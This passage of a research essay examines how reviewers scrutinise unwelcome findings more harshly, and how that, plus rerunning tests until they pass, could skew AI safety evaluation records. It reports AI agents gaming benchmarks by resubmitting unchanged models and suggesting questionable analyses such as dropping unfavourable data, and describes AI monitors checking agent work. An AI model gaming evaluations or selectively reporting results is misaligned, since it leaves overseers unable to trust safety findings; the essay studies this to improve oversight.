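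The experiments suggest that a deadline may make review more even by reducing reviewers' scrutiny of unwelcome findings. Molden and Higgins similarly described people as less critical of unfavourable evidence when they could not put in extra mental effort. But Bago and colleagues measured agreement, and a hurried reviewer who objects less to an unwelcome finding has also had less chance to find a real flaw.

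Haste can increase bias when people rely on something they notice at a glance. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Lay-Inferences*, asked students in Israel to grade an essay whose author had a name typical of one ethnic group or another. The name affected grades more under time pressure. A reviewer with time to read only the conclusion might likewise accept or reject the finding on that alone.

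The kind of deadline probably matters as well. Bago and colleagues limited the time for each argument, so participants could not shift time from one to another. Reviewers usually have one deadline for several pieces of work and can divide their time as they please. The table applies the earlier figure of a 30% chance of catching a flaw per reading to one welcome and one unwelcome finding.

| | Flaws caught in welcome finding | Flaws caught in unwelcome finding |
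|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time: one reading and up to three readings | 30% | 66% |
| Time limit per finding: one reading each | 30% | 30% |
| Two readings in total, both spent on the unwelcome finding | 0% | 51% |

Limiting the time spent on each finding removes the asymmetry in this example, but only by making the reviewer miss more flaws in the unwelcome finding. Limiting the total time makes the asymmetry worse if the reviewer saves time by skipping the welcome finding. This can happen even if she reads fairly. More time would help only if she spent it on the finding she was inclined to accept.

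### Assigning someone to object

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the view that the others favour. This directs criticism at welcome conclusions, which are the most likely to escape it. However, people may discount objections from someone who is only playing a part. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, found that a devil's advocate made groups' search for information less one-sided, but that real disagreement among members helped more.

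In Little and Nunnari's experiment on assigned sides, knowing in advance that they would have to argue for a proposal changed what participants took from the information about it. This bias would be a problem in a judge, but it could help a critic look for faults that everyone else would rather not find. If so, the critic should know the assignment before reading the finding, because reading it first, and perhaps liking it, would weaken the effect.

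A critic rewarded for raising objections may exaggerate trivial ones, so someone else should decide whether the faults are real and how much they matter. That person may still judge the faults more harshly if she dislikes the finding. A group can instead ask reviewers to judge the methods before they know the result, so they can't tell whether it is welcome.

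## Does judging a study before seeing its results remove the asymmetry?

Judging a study before seeing its results removes the asymmetry from only part of the review. Reviewers can't fit their standards to a conclusion they haven't seen, but someone eventually has to look at the results and can then treat welcome and unwelcome findings differently. Researchers have mostly studied what journals publish under this kind of review, and have rarely studied how many flaws the reviewers catch.

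*The Null Result Penalty* reports that economists rate studies lower when they find no effect, even when every other feature is the same. The economists considered these studies less important, less publishable and less precisely estimated, although the precision was identical. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students, and larger when experts had predicted a big effect. A reader who had seen only the design and sample size could not have let the result distort their judgment of precision.

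Hiding the result is also easier for reviewers than considering the opposite, because they don't have to notice their own bias or imagine a different outcome.

### Finished studies and registered reports

In results-blind review of a finished study, the authors do the research as usual, then remove the results and discussion from the manuscript. Reviewers judge the question and the methods, and the editor accepts or rejects the study on that basis. After that decision, the authors put the results back, and someone checks that they used the analysis they described.

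Review of a registered report starts earlier, before the researchers collect any data. They submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and can still make changes that reviewers ask for. If the plan is good enough, the journal gives it "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They then do the research and submit the full article for a second review. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony's 2023 doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, traces a looser version to a parapsychology journal in the 1970s. Psychology journals introduced the modern format around 2013, and more than 300 journals have since offered it.

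| Who knows the result? | Finished study | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors writing the methods | Usually yes | No |
| Reviewers judging the methods | No | No |
| Editor deciding on acceptance | Sometimes | No |
| Reviewers checking the final article | Yes | Yes |

Authors who know the result can rewrite the design to fit it, or prepare several designs and submit the one that worked. Ben Ansell and David Samuels, the editors of *Comparative Political Studies*, described this problem to Good Authority, a political science website, after their journal tried results-blind review. Some of their reviewers refused to believe that authors didn't know their results when they submitted.

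An editor who has seen the result can also let it influence the decision, for instance by choosing harsher reviewers for an unwelcome study.

Reviewers know the result by the second review of a registered report. They can't reject the study for it, but they can ask for extra analyses and decide whether a departure from the plan is serious. If they ask for five more analyses of an unwelcome result and none of a welcome one, the asymmetry has returned. A vague hypothesis makes this easier, because reviewers can argue afterwards about what would have counted as support. O'Mahony expected registered reports to state their hypotheses more clearly than ordinary articles do, but on average 69% of the hypotheses in a registered report were clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in an ordinary article.

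Hiding the result also can't even out the search for mistakes that researchers make after reviewers have approved the methods, such as an arithmetic error. Nichols and Hull's wrong logarithms could have survived a results-blind review of their plan. The reviewer described earlier catches 30% of flaws in welcome findings and 66% in unwelcome ones. If half of all flaws are in the design and half in its execution, judging designs blind would narrow that gap from 36 percentage points to 18.

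### A special issue reviewed without results

*Comparative Political Studies* tested results-free review in a 2016 special issue. Authors could submit a plan for research they had not yet done or a completed study without its results. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) reports that 19 manuscripts arrived. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight manuscripts without review, and ten went to reviewers. The journal accepted three after revisions, and the editors saw no results before making these decisions.

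All three accepted papers were closer to registered reports than to finished studies. In two, the researchers had not yet collected their data, and in the third, they had collected it but did not know what it showed. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about finished studies whose authors already know the results.

Reviewers wrote mainly about theory and whether the proposed test matched it. For every submission with fieldwork, they asked whether the authors knew enough about the country. They also objected when authors listed so many hypotheses that one was almost bound to succeed. The editors thought these reviews were better than the journal's usual ones, but they were assessing their own experiment, and there was no comparison group of reviewers who saw the same manuscripts with results.

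Even with the results hidden, reviewers kept asking whether a study would be worth publishing if its hypotheses failed. For many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones, they thought it would not. Some had found the theory implausible from the start, so they saw little value in a study that found no support for it. Others thought a failed test would show only that the test was poor.

This is still a preference for positive results, but reviewers applied it without knowing what any particular study had found, so it can't single out a study that found nothing. It may instead push authors towards modest questions to which any answer is interesting, and the special issue's editors disagreed about whether that would be good for their field. One of the three accepted studies tested whether images of rulers increase support for the government of the United Arab Emirates. It found no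 effect, and the journal published it as promised.

### Fewer positive results

Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary articles. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared the two in psychology in 2021, using only the first hypothesis in each paper. O'Mahony later compared 170 registered reports with 340 ordinary articles and counted every hypothesis she could identify. She matched each report with two articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as she could find.

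| Hypotheses supported | Registered reports | Ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis only | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony, average per article, including partial support | 46% | 78% |
| O'Mahony, average per article, full support only | 35% | 62% |

The gap was 52 points in the first comparison and 32 in O'Mahony's, if partial support counts. Nearly all of the difference between the two comparisons is in the ordinary articles. Scheel and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary articles may put their successful hypotheses first, which would have inflated the 96%. They also had not matched the articles by journal or topic. O'Mahony's smaller gap is therefore probably the better estimate, although she knew which articles were registered reports when she classified their results.

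Results-blind review changes what authors do as well as how reviewers judge. Authors can't easily adjust the analysis until it gives a positive result, or invent a hypothesis after seeing the data, and they have less reason to abandon a disappointing study. The gap in positive results is therefore not necessarily due to reviewers of ordinary articles letting through many false positives that results-blind reviewers would have stopped. In Brodeur and colleagues' data, the excess of barely significant results also seems to arise mostly before submission, so reviewers may account for only a small part of the gap.

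Researchers also choose whether to submit a registered report. Those who doubt a hypothesis have more to gain from guaranteed publication than those who expect it to succeed, so registered reports may test less likely hypotheses. Matching articles by journal and topic does not solve this problem. Replications, which might fail more often, explain little of the difference in results between registered reports and standard articles. In Scheel and colleagues' sample, the share of registered reports with a supported hypothesis was between 43% and 50% with or without replications.

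In preregistration, as in a registered report, researchers record their plans in advance, but the journal does not promise to publish the study. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Contrary to earlier research, it did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies. This suggests that recording a plan is not enough to lower that share and that the promise of publication matters. But the same pattern would appear if researchers who doubted their hypotheses tended to choose registered reports and more hopeful ones chose preregistration.

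### Do results-blind reviewers catch more flaws?

Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers review pairs of papers drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers in psychology and neuroscience. The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021) reports that the registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, which included novelty and creativity. Their biggest advantage was in the rigour of methods and analysis.

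O'Mahony notes that most of the reviewers correctly guessed which papers were registered reports. Reviewers who admired the format may have given those papers higher marks. Even if the ratings are fair, they show only that the published papers were better. Researchers who choose registered reports may be more careful, or may work harder on a plan that strangers will inspect.

In *Registered Reports*, Scheel (2020) describes the process as highly potent at finding flaws with a hypothesis. That is plausible for flaws in the design, but none of these comparisons counted the flaws that reviewers caught or missed. Mahoney's experiment did. His referees who saw no results made the most generous recommendations, and most of them did not mention his accidental error, so even-handed reviewers may also be lenient.

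Random assignment would separate the effect of the format from the effect of who chooses it. The Scientist's *Reviewing results free manuscripts* describes plans for a randomized trial of results-free review at *BMC Psychology*, and *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) outlines one for registered reports. To measure asymmetric scrutiny, researchers would also have to plant errors in both the design and the analysis of the studies under review, and vary whether the result was welcome.

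Psychologists still recommend registered reports. *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025) points to ample evidence that choosing papers by their results has distorted the published literature. This is a good reason to use the format even if its reviewers miss as many flaws as other reviewers do, because journals would at least stop rejecting sound studies for finding no effect.

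### What reviewers lose

A surprising result can be a clue that something went wrong. In the earlier example, an unexpected "unsafe" result cut the reviewer's trust in the test from 80% to 44%. If she doesn't know the result, her trust stays at 80%.

Findley and colleagues discuss a 2014 article on canvassing and support for gay marriage, which its journal retracted over alleged fraud. They suggest that reviewers who had not seen the results might have examined its data collection more closely. That may be so, but those reviewers would not have known that the article reported a much larger and longer-lasting effect than nearly all earlier research on persuasion.

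Reviewers who know the result can also use it to decide which faults to look for. A small sample or noisy measurements can hide a real effect, while an omitted variable can create a false one. A reviewer who has seen a positive result can concentrate on the faults that might have produced it, but a results-blind reviewer has to look for both kinds. This takes longer, but it means someone looks for the faults that would matter if the result turned out to be welcome.

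Reviewers could still use the result as a clue to hidden faults if they judged the study twice. They would record their view of the methods first, then see the result and say whether it made them suspect a fault they could not have seen before. They could then ask for a check of the data, but they could not object to a sample size they had already accepted.

Exploratory research is hard to judge before the results are known because researchers don't know in advance what they will look for. Findley and colleagues invited qualitative research but received no case studies, historical comparisons or ethnographic work. They point out that the evidence often shapes the question there, so authors can't describe the study without describing what they found. Registered reports do allow exploratory analyses, but authors usually have to present them separately from the planned ones.

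The researchers who studied rulers' images told Good Authority that early review had improved their design, and that they were relieved that publication was guaranteed when they found nothing. But they also felt bound to the accepted plan when they thought of useful changes, and delays in the research nearly made them miss the journal's deadline. Ansell and Samuels objected that reviewers had no data to question before the journal committed to publishing. They said the journal was unlikely to try early review again.

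### Which AI evaluations could reviewers judge this way?

The evidence on results-blind review comes from academic journals, so we are only inferring that it would work for AI evaluations. Results-blind review should suit evaluations with a fixed design. Suppose a developer wants to measure how often a model helps users break into computer networks. Before any agent runs the test, a reviewer could judge the test requests, the grading rule, how hard the agents will try to get past the model's refusals, and what rate of help would count as unsafe. She could also decide on later checks in advance, such as grading 50 randomly chosen answers by hand whatever the result. The same approach could also work for comparisons of two versions of a model and for trials that measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task.

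Removing the result from a finished evaluation would protect much less, because agents can often repeat a test easily. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a test. If a team tries five versions and the outcomes are independent, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least one. The team could then submit that version without its result, and the reviewer might see nothing wrong with it. To prevent this, the reviewer would need to approve the design before the first run or see a complete log of the runs.

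Results-blind review is a poor fit for open-ended testing. People who search for unexpected failures change their approach after each answer, so they can't describe the whole test beforehand. If they find a transcript in which the model sabotages its task, that transcript is the finding, and a reviewer has little to judge without it. The reviewer could still set a minimum amount of searching in advance, which matters most when testers report finding nothing. Results-blind review can't work for incident investigations, because they start from something that has already gone wrong.

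## What does uneven review do to a large stream of safety findings?

Uneven review would leave a developer's records with too many findings of whichever kind its reviewers hoped for. Nobody has measured the relevant error rates at an AI developer, so the calculation below is an illustration that uses assumed rates, and one of its two main results depends heavily on them.

### A thousand findings

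Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 safety findings. Half conclude that a model is safe in some respect and half that it is unsafe, and 20% of each kind are flawed. The reviewers want the model to be safe. They catch 25% of the flaws in welcome findings and 71% of the flaws in unwelcome ones, the rates at which Mahoney's referees pointed out his accidental error. Mahoney did not measure false rejections, so assume reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound welcome findings and 20% of sound unwelcome ones.

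| | "Safe" findings | "Unsafe" findings |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed findings accepted | 75 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Sound findings accepted | 380 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Total accepted | 455 | 349 |
| Flawed share of those accepted | 16.5% | 8.3% |

The agents produced equal numbers of each kind, but 57% of the findings left in the record are "safe" ones. Someone who simply counted them would think the evidence favoured safety. She should also trust a surviving "unsafe" finding more than a surviving "safe" one, since it is only half as likely to be flawed. (A flawed finding can still be correct, because a badly graded test sometimes gives the right answer.)

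If f is the share of findings that are flawed, d the flaw-detection rate and r the false-rejection rate, then

share accepted = (1 − f)(1 − r) + f(1 − d)

flawed share of those accepted = f(1 − d) / share accepted

The result reverses if the reviewers want the model to be unsafe, as testers might if the developer pays them for each failure they find. The record then contains 455 "unsafe" findings, 16.5% of them flawed, and 349 "safe" findings, 8.3% of them flawed, so the "safe" findings are now more reliable. The developer may then hold back a harmless model.

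A developer could require one reviewer of each kind to approve every finding. If the reviewers judged independently, 326 findings would pass on each side, and 6.7% of those would be flawed. This would remove the tilt, but together the reviewers would reject 96 of the 400 sound findings on each side.

### How much depends on the assumed rates?

The record contains 106 more "safe" findings than "unsafe" ones. The difference in flaw detection accounts for only 46 of them, and more than half come from the assumed false-rejection rates. The 71% detection rate is based on only 14 referees.

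A larger experiment found a much smaller difference in detection. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) used a data exercise for applicants for World Bank research jobs. Applicants read about real trials in which matching teaching to pupils' level had raised test scores, then estimated the effect of an invented programme of the same kind in two states. The data used 99 for missing scores, as stated in the accompanying notes. Applicants who treated the 99s as real scores would find that the programme helped pupils in one state, as they expected, and harmed them in the other. Ferman and Finamor randomized which state came first.

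Among the 788 applicants in the main analysis, 7.8% of those whose first result was expected caught the mistake. Ferman and Finamor estimate that an unexpected result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, or almost a fifth. This estimate is borderline significant (p = 0.05) and comes from a comparison they had not planned. The planned comparison gave an estimate of 1.0 point, with much more uncertainty. The applicants were also checking their own work, and the experiment varied what they expected, not what they wanted.

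The next table uses the same false-rejection rates, 5% and 20%, but detection rates from three experiments. For the experiment by Emerson and colleagues, the positive version of the manuscript counts as the welcome one.

| Source of detection rates | Welcome | Unwelcome | "Safe" accepted (flawed) | "Unsafe" accepted (flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | 25% | 71% | 455 (16.5%) | 349 (8.3%) |
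| Emerson and colleagues | 8% | 17% | 472 (19.5%) | 403 (20.6%) |
| Ferman and Finamor | 7.8% | 9.2% | 472 (19.5%) | 411 (22.1%) |

The record tilts towards "safe" in every row, but the surviving "unsafe" findings are more reliable only in the first. They are more reliable if

(1 − d) / (1 − r)

is lower for unwelcome findings than for welcome ones. Harsh reviewers therefore have to be good at telling flawed findings from sound ones. If they catch few extra flaws and reject many more sound findings, the unwelcome findings that remain are no more trustworthy than the welcome ones.

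Reviewers who catch so few flaws would probably also reject fewer than 20% of sound findings. If they rejected 5% of sound findings on each side, Ferman and Finamor's detection rates would leave 472 "safe" findings and 471 "unsafe" ones, with almost no tilt.

### Rerunning a test until it passes

Reviewers who dislike an "unsafe" result can ask the agents to run the test again, which may be easier than looking for a flaw. Suppose, as before, that a test flags an unsafe model 80% of the time. If every flag triggers a rerun and the team accepts the first pass, the chance that the model passes within n independent tests is

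1 − 0.8ⁿ

which gives the earlier figure of 67% for five tests.

Drug manufacturers have had the same problem. BioPharm International, a trade publication, describes "testing into compliance", in which a manufacturer retests a batch until one sample meets the specification, then accepts the batch because of that pass. The practice became a major issue after a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and Barr Laboratories.

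A reviewer learns much less from a pass if she doesn't know how many tests came before it. Suppose she starts 90% sure that a model is safe, and the test wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time.

| What the reviewer knows | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| It passed its only test | 2% |
| It passed one of up to five tests | 7% |
| It failed four tests and passed the fifth | 99% |

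If the report mentions only the final pass, she can't tell these situations apart.

Rerunning a test can still make sense when false alarms are common. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examines software tests for the Chromium web browser. An average version had about 250 "flaky" tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. Developers were expected to investigate a failure only if it happened in all five reruns. But 38.3% of the tests that had revealed real faults had also been flaky at some point, so a history of false alarms was a poor reason to ignore a test. Under the same rule, a safety test that flags an unsafe model 80% of the time would trigger an investigation only 33% of the time.

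The 67% figure assumes the five tests are independent. If a model gives nearly the same answers each time, repeating an identical test will mostly repeat the first result. But agents can easily change the test between runs. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who use a language model to analyse data, then reword its instructions or adjust its settings until they get a significant result. An ordinary replication with the reported settings may get the same result and so fail to expose the selection.

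Some AI agents already rerun tests in the hope of a better score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents devised training methods to reduce failures such as deception, and a separate program scored the results on safety benchmarks. Monitoring after the runs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

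That rate is low, although monitoring counts only the cheating it detects. Honestly picking the best score also inflated the results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high.

Agents may also help people get the result they want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff compare versions of a product. The staff wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested questionable methods, such as dropping days with unfavourable readings. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no significant cheating of this kind in two case studies. The agents started with more marketable claims but gave them up for negative results. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest agents don't always favour the more attractive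 conclusion.

### What does volume change?

A larger stream of findings leaves reviewers less time for each one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents will make more errors in total because they produce more research, and that reviewers under pressure to get through it will miss more of them.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, works out what readers should do when papers become cheap to write but attention stays scarce. A reader can ignore a paper, check it or trust it without checking. Let p be the chance that the paper is correct, c the cost of checking it, V the value of using a correct paper and D the damage from using an incorrect one. Unless checking is too expensive to be worthwhile at all, the reader should check papers for which

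c / V ≤ p < 1 − c / D

She should ignore papers below this range and trust those above it. As papers multiply, each check takes attention away from more of them, so c rises and the range shrinks from both ends. Readers who already check as many papers as they can will check the same number however many appear, so the share they check falls towards zero as writing a paper comes to take almost no effort.

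Kuhle's p stands for an author's reputation, but we can also apply the rule to expected and unexpected safety findings. In the earlier example, the reviewer who was 90% sure of a model's safety thought a "safe" result was 99% likely to be right and an "unsafe" result 50% likely. With V = 1, D = 2 and a checking cost of 0.1, she checks findings she considers between 10% and 95% likely to be right, so she trusts the "safe" result and checks the "unsafe" one. If the cost rises to 0.55, the range narrows to between 55% and 72.5%, so she still trusts the "safe" result but ignores the "unsafe" one without checking it.

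Overloaded reviewers could therefore go from checking surprising findings more closely to dismissing them automatically, even if they have no preference about the results. But in Kuhle's analysis, ignoring a paper does no harm. Since ignoring a warning about a dangerous model could do great harm, a careful developer should keep checking for longer than this rule suggests.

The problem shrinks if AI reduces the work of checking findings faster than it reduces the work of writing them. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using an economic model of peer review. In the model, making research easier to produce can eventually reduce both reviewers' capacity and the amount of verified knowledge, but it reduces neither when the quality of research is easy to see.

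Having AI do the checking has not always worked so far. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomized study in which 103 teams tested whether research could be reproduced. Human-only teams scored 94%, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams about 37%. Newer AI systems may do better.

A larger stream also gives a team more results to choose from. An unsafe model that passes only a fifth of its tests will pass about 40 out of 200, enough to fill a long report with favorable results.

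More findings reduce the effects of chance but do not remove the bias. With the original rates, "safe" findings make up about 57% of the accepted record whether the agents submit 1,000 findings or 100,000, so the larger record may look more trustworthy while being just as biased. Ferman and Finamor make the same distinction between chance and bias for coding errors. The errors that researchers miss mostly add scatter if they are equally likely to catch an error whatever result it produces, but push the evidence in one direction if they catch more of the errors that produce surprising results.

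Ferman and Finamor are particularly concerned about placebo tests, which researchers run where they expect to find no effect. If an error hides a real effect in such a test, the result looks like a successful check. The same could happen with a safety test that everyone expects a model to pass.

Findings can also share errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would.

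Kuhle calculates when shared errors would overwhelm a large body of research. Suppose some papers simply repeat one AI's answer, while the rest are independent and each have a chance q of being right. Reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI but only a share k of those that disagree. The majority of accepted papers is then reliably right only if the share that repeats the AI's answer, before review, is below

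1 − 1 / (q(1 + k))

If q is 80% and reviewers accept everything, the limit is 37.5%. If they accept only half of the papers that disagree, the limit falls to 16.7%. A developer that got nearly all its findings from agents built on the same model could be far above both limits, depending on how often the agents made the same mistakes.

### Does more testing correct the record?

More testing usually corrects a false belief, but it can strengthen the belief if too few contrary results are recorded. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues show this for scientific claims in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016). In their analysis, readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each published result but do not allow for unpublished results. They stop updating once they are nearly sure that the claim is true or false.

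The same method shows what would happen to the belief that an unsafe model is safe. In the rerun example, a safe model passes 90% of tests and an unsafe one passes 20%. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 4.5, and a flag divides them by 8. If w is the share of recorded results that are passes, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

w × ln 4.5 − (1 − w) × ln 8

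This is positive when w is above 58%. At that point, each new result makes an unsafe model look safer on average.

Suppose the record includes every pass. For an unsafe model, w then exceeds 58% only if the record includes fewer than 18% of the flags. In the thousand-finding illustration, "unsafe" findings survive review about 77% as often as "safe" ones. Uneven review on that scale would slow the discovery that a model was unsafe, but would not prevent it.

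Real selection can be much stronger. Nissen and colleagues describe an analysis of registered antidepressant studies in which 37 of 38 studies with positive results appeared in print as positive, while only 3 of 24 negative studies appeared as negative.

Unrecorded reruns are more dangerous than uneven review in this example. If a team allows up to four tests and records only the last result, an unsafe model ends with a pass 59% of the time, which is enough to move beliefs in the wrong direction even if reviewers accept every flag that reaches them. Nissen and colleagues similarly found that false claims become accepted much more often when studies produce more false positives than readers assume. In one of their examples, this could happen even if journals published every negative result.

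Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim may not help. When the average result pushes belief in the wrong direction, a stricter standard exposes readers to more misleading results, and Nissen and colleagues found that it can even increase the acceptance of false claims. A more effective remedy was for journals to publish negative results more readily as a claim became widely believed. A developer could similarly make it easier to record an "unsafe" finding about a model that everyone considers safe.

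### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how several review and audit rules affect the thousand findings at the original rates, assuming that an audit always establishes whether a finding is sound.

| Rule | Flawed "safe" findings in the record | Sound "unsafe" findings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 75 | 80 |
| Equal depth, same total effort | 52 | 50 |
| Equal depth, as strict as for unwelcome findings | 29 | 80 |
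| Audit 100 accepted findings of either kind | 66 | 80 |
| Audit 100 accepted "safe" findings | 59 | 80 |
| Audit 100 rejected "unsafe" findings | 75 | 27 |

Fixing the depth of review in advance removes the tilt, but it may not reduce the total number of mistakes. The second row assumes that, with equal effort, both kinds of finding get the average of the two detection rates and of the two false-rejection rates. The record then contains fewer flawed "safe" findings but more flawed "unsafe" ones, and the total stays at 104. In practice the total might fall slightly, because a first reading tends to catch more flaws than a third. Giving every finding the stricter review removes far more flaws, but it takes more effort and rejects 80 sound findings of each kind.

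Audits of accepted findings can't recover warnings that reviewers have already rejected. In the illustration, about 16 of every 100 accepted "safe" findings are flawed, while 53 of every 100 rejected "unsafe" findings are sound. The second number depends on the assumed false-rejection rate, but it would still be 22 if that rate were only 5%. A developer with limited time for audits should therefore include the rejected findings.

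Auditors can estimate the share of accepted findings that are flawed to within about 7 percentage points by checking a random sample of 100, even if the record contains tens of thousands. They would have to vary the test instead of only repeating the reported version, which the team may have chosen because it passed. But checking a small sample leaves most of the flawed findings in a large record, so audits also need to make people more careful.

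*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) describes a simulation of competing laboratories. Without audits, the rate of false positives rose to the highest possible level in all but 0.2% of the simulations. Audits removed laboratories with many false positives and made related laboratories take more care. However, the researchers built that extra care into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real laboratories would respond the same way.

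A developer could test whether reviewers are uneven by planting the same flaw in findings with opposite conclusions and comparing how often reviewers catch it. If the true detection rates were 25% and 71%, roughly 15 planted flaws on each side would usually be enough to detect the difference. With Emerson and colleagues' rates, the developer would need about 200 on each side, and with Ferman and Finamor's, about 6,000. Only a very large stream of findings could hide that many. The developer would also need to include findings it knew to be sound, to measure false rejections.

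In similar tests, journal reviewers have caught few errors overall. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found, on average, about three or fewer of the nine major errors planted in each paper. In a 1998 experiment described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a version for AI research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. They warn that agents may make mistakes unlike any that people make. Reviewers could therefore catch planted flaws that people designed and still miss the agents' own mistakes.

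A log of rejections and reruns would let readers correct for uneven review, though it would not itself change any number in the table. They could see that the agents had submitted 500 findings on each side, or that a model had failed four tests before it passed. Kuhle proposes something similar for science, with AI summaries that draw on every preprint instead of only the papers that passed review. Such summaries help only while enough of the papers are independent.

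Drug manufacturers already have to keep part of such a log. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says that a manufacturer must investigate every result outside the specification and keep a written record, even if it rejects the batch. The manufacturer should not blame a laboratory error unless the investigation clearly establishes one. A similar rule for AI evaluations would stop a team from dismissing an "unsafe" result as a grading mistake without showing what the mistake was. But the FDA guidance is mainly about failed tests, so a laboratory could follow it and still overlook an error that turned a failure into a pass.

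## Which safety findings are unwelcome inside an AI developer, and how are they checked?

No published experiment appears to measure asymmetric scrutiny in an AI developer's own safety review. The only evidence is indirect, consisting of the incentives of the people involved and some records of how people checked particular findings. It seldom shows how they would have treated the opposite result.

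### Who wants which answer?

A finding that a model is safe suits anyone who has promised customers a launch date. A finding shortly before release that it is unsafe may mean weeks of retraining, during which a rival may release its own model. Other people at the company may prefer the unsafe finding. A red team, whose job is to make a model misbehave, can prove its worth by finding something, and a safety researcher may hope for evidence of a danger she has warned about. Outside critics may hope for the same evidence, and may check it no harder than the company's staff check good news. All of this is inferred from people's positions, and nobody has measured how strong these wishes are.

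When people want different answers, their biases can offset each other, as they can when people hold opposing beliefs. This doesn't happen when everyone wants the same answer. For example, the launch team would welcome a finding that a new training method makes a model less deceptive, and so would the safety researchers who want such methods to work. AI agents have begun to produce many findings of this kind.

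### Agents that look for fixes

In the experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten model failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model and trying to improve its benchmark scores. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training.

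Much of the checking took place before anyone knew the score. An agent first had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data, and another compared the code with the paper. As with the review of a registered report, this order prevents a monitor from being more lenient with a method because it scored well. The later search for cheating covered all 1,601 attempts, whatever their scores. Only flagged attempts got a second, full reading, so that reading could clear an honest agent but could not catch cheating that the first had missed.

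The researchers also tried the leading methods on tests that the agents had not been able to practise for. On a hidden benchmark, the top method improved the model for all ten failures. The methods the researchers selected for further testing beat the untrained model in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Luck in the original scores would not carry over to Petri, so most of the improvements are probably real.

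The check for side effects was more lenient. A method failed only if the retrained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the untrained model's, so a method that caused a small but real loss of ability could easily pass. This put the burden of proof on the unwelcome conclusion that the fix does harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so a method could also have damaged something they did not test.

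Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method outscored the researchers' ideas on all seven failures for which they submitted any. But the researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and could not revise them, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 methods. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, compared with about one for the best of four. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

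Anthropic reports in its public summary that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score "through iterative testing", while the human researchers closed 20%. That is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that the humans had only one try. The paper's title claims success on "well-characterized" failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's research blog, drops that limit and adds "reliably".

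The limit matters because automated research can produce a convincing solution with an error that nobody notices, leaving the developer confident and wrong. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from research that finds no way to align a model, where the developer at least knows about the failure. They expect unnoticed errors mainly in fuzzy tasks that people find hard to judge. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure.

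### Sceptics grading the agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reached a less flattering conclusion with the same Claude model. Its researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credit for each. Each paper's own authors then graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agents scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders complained of badly chosen data and of sweeping negative conclusions drawn from a few small experiments.

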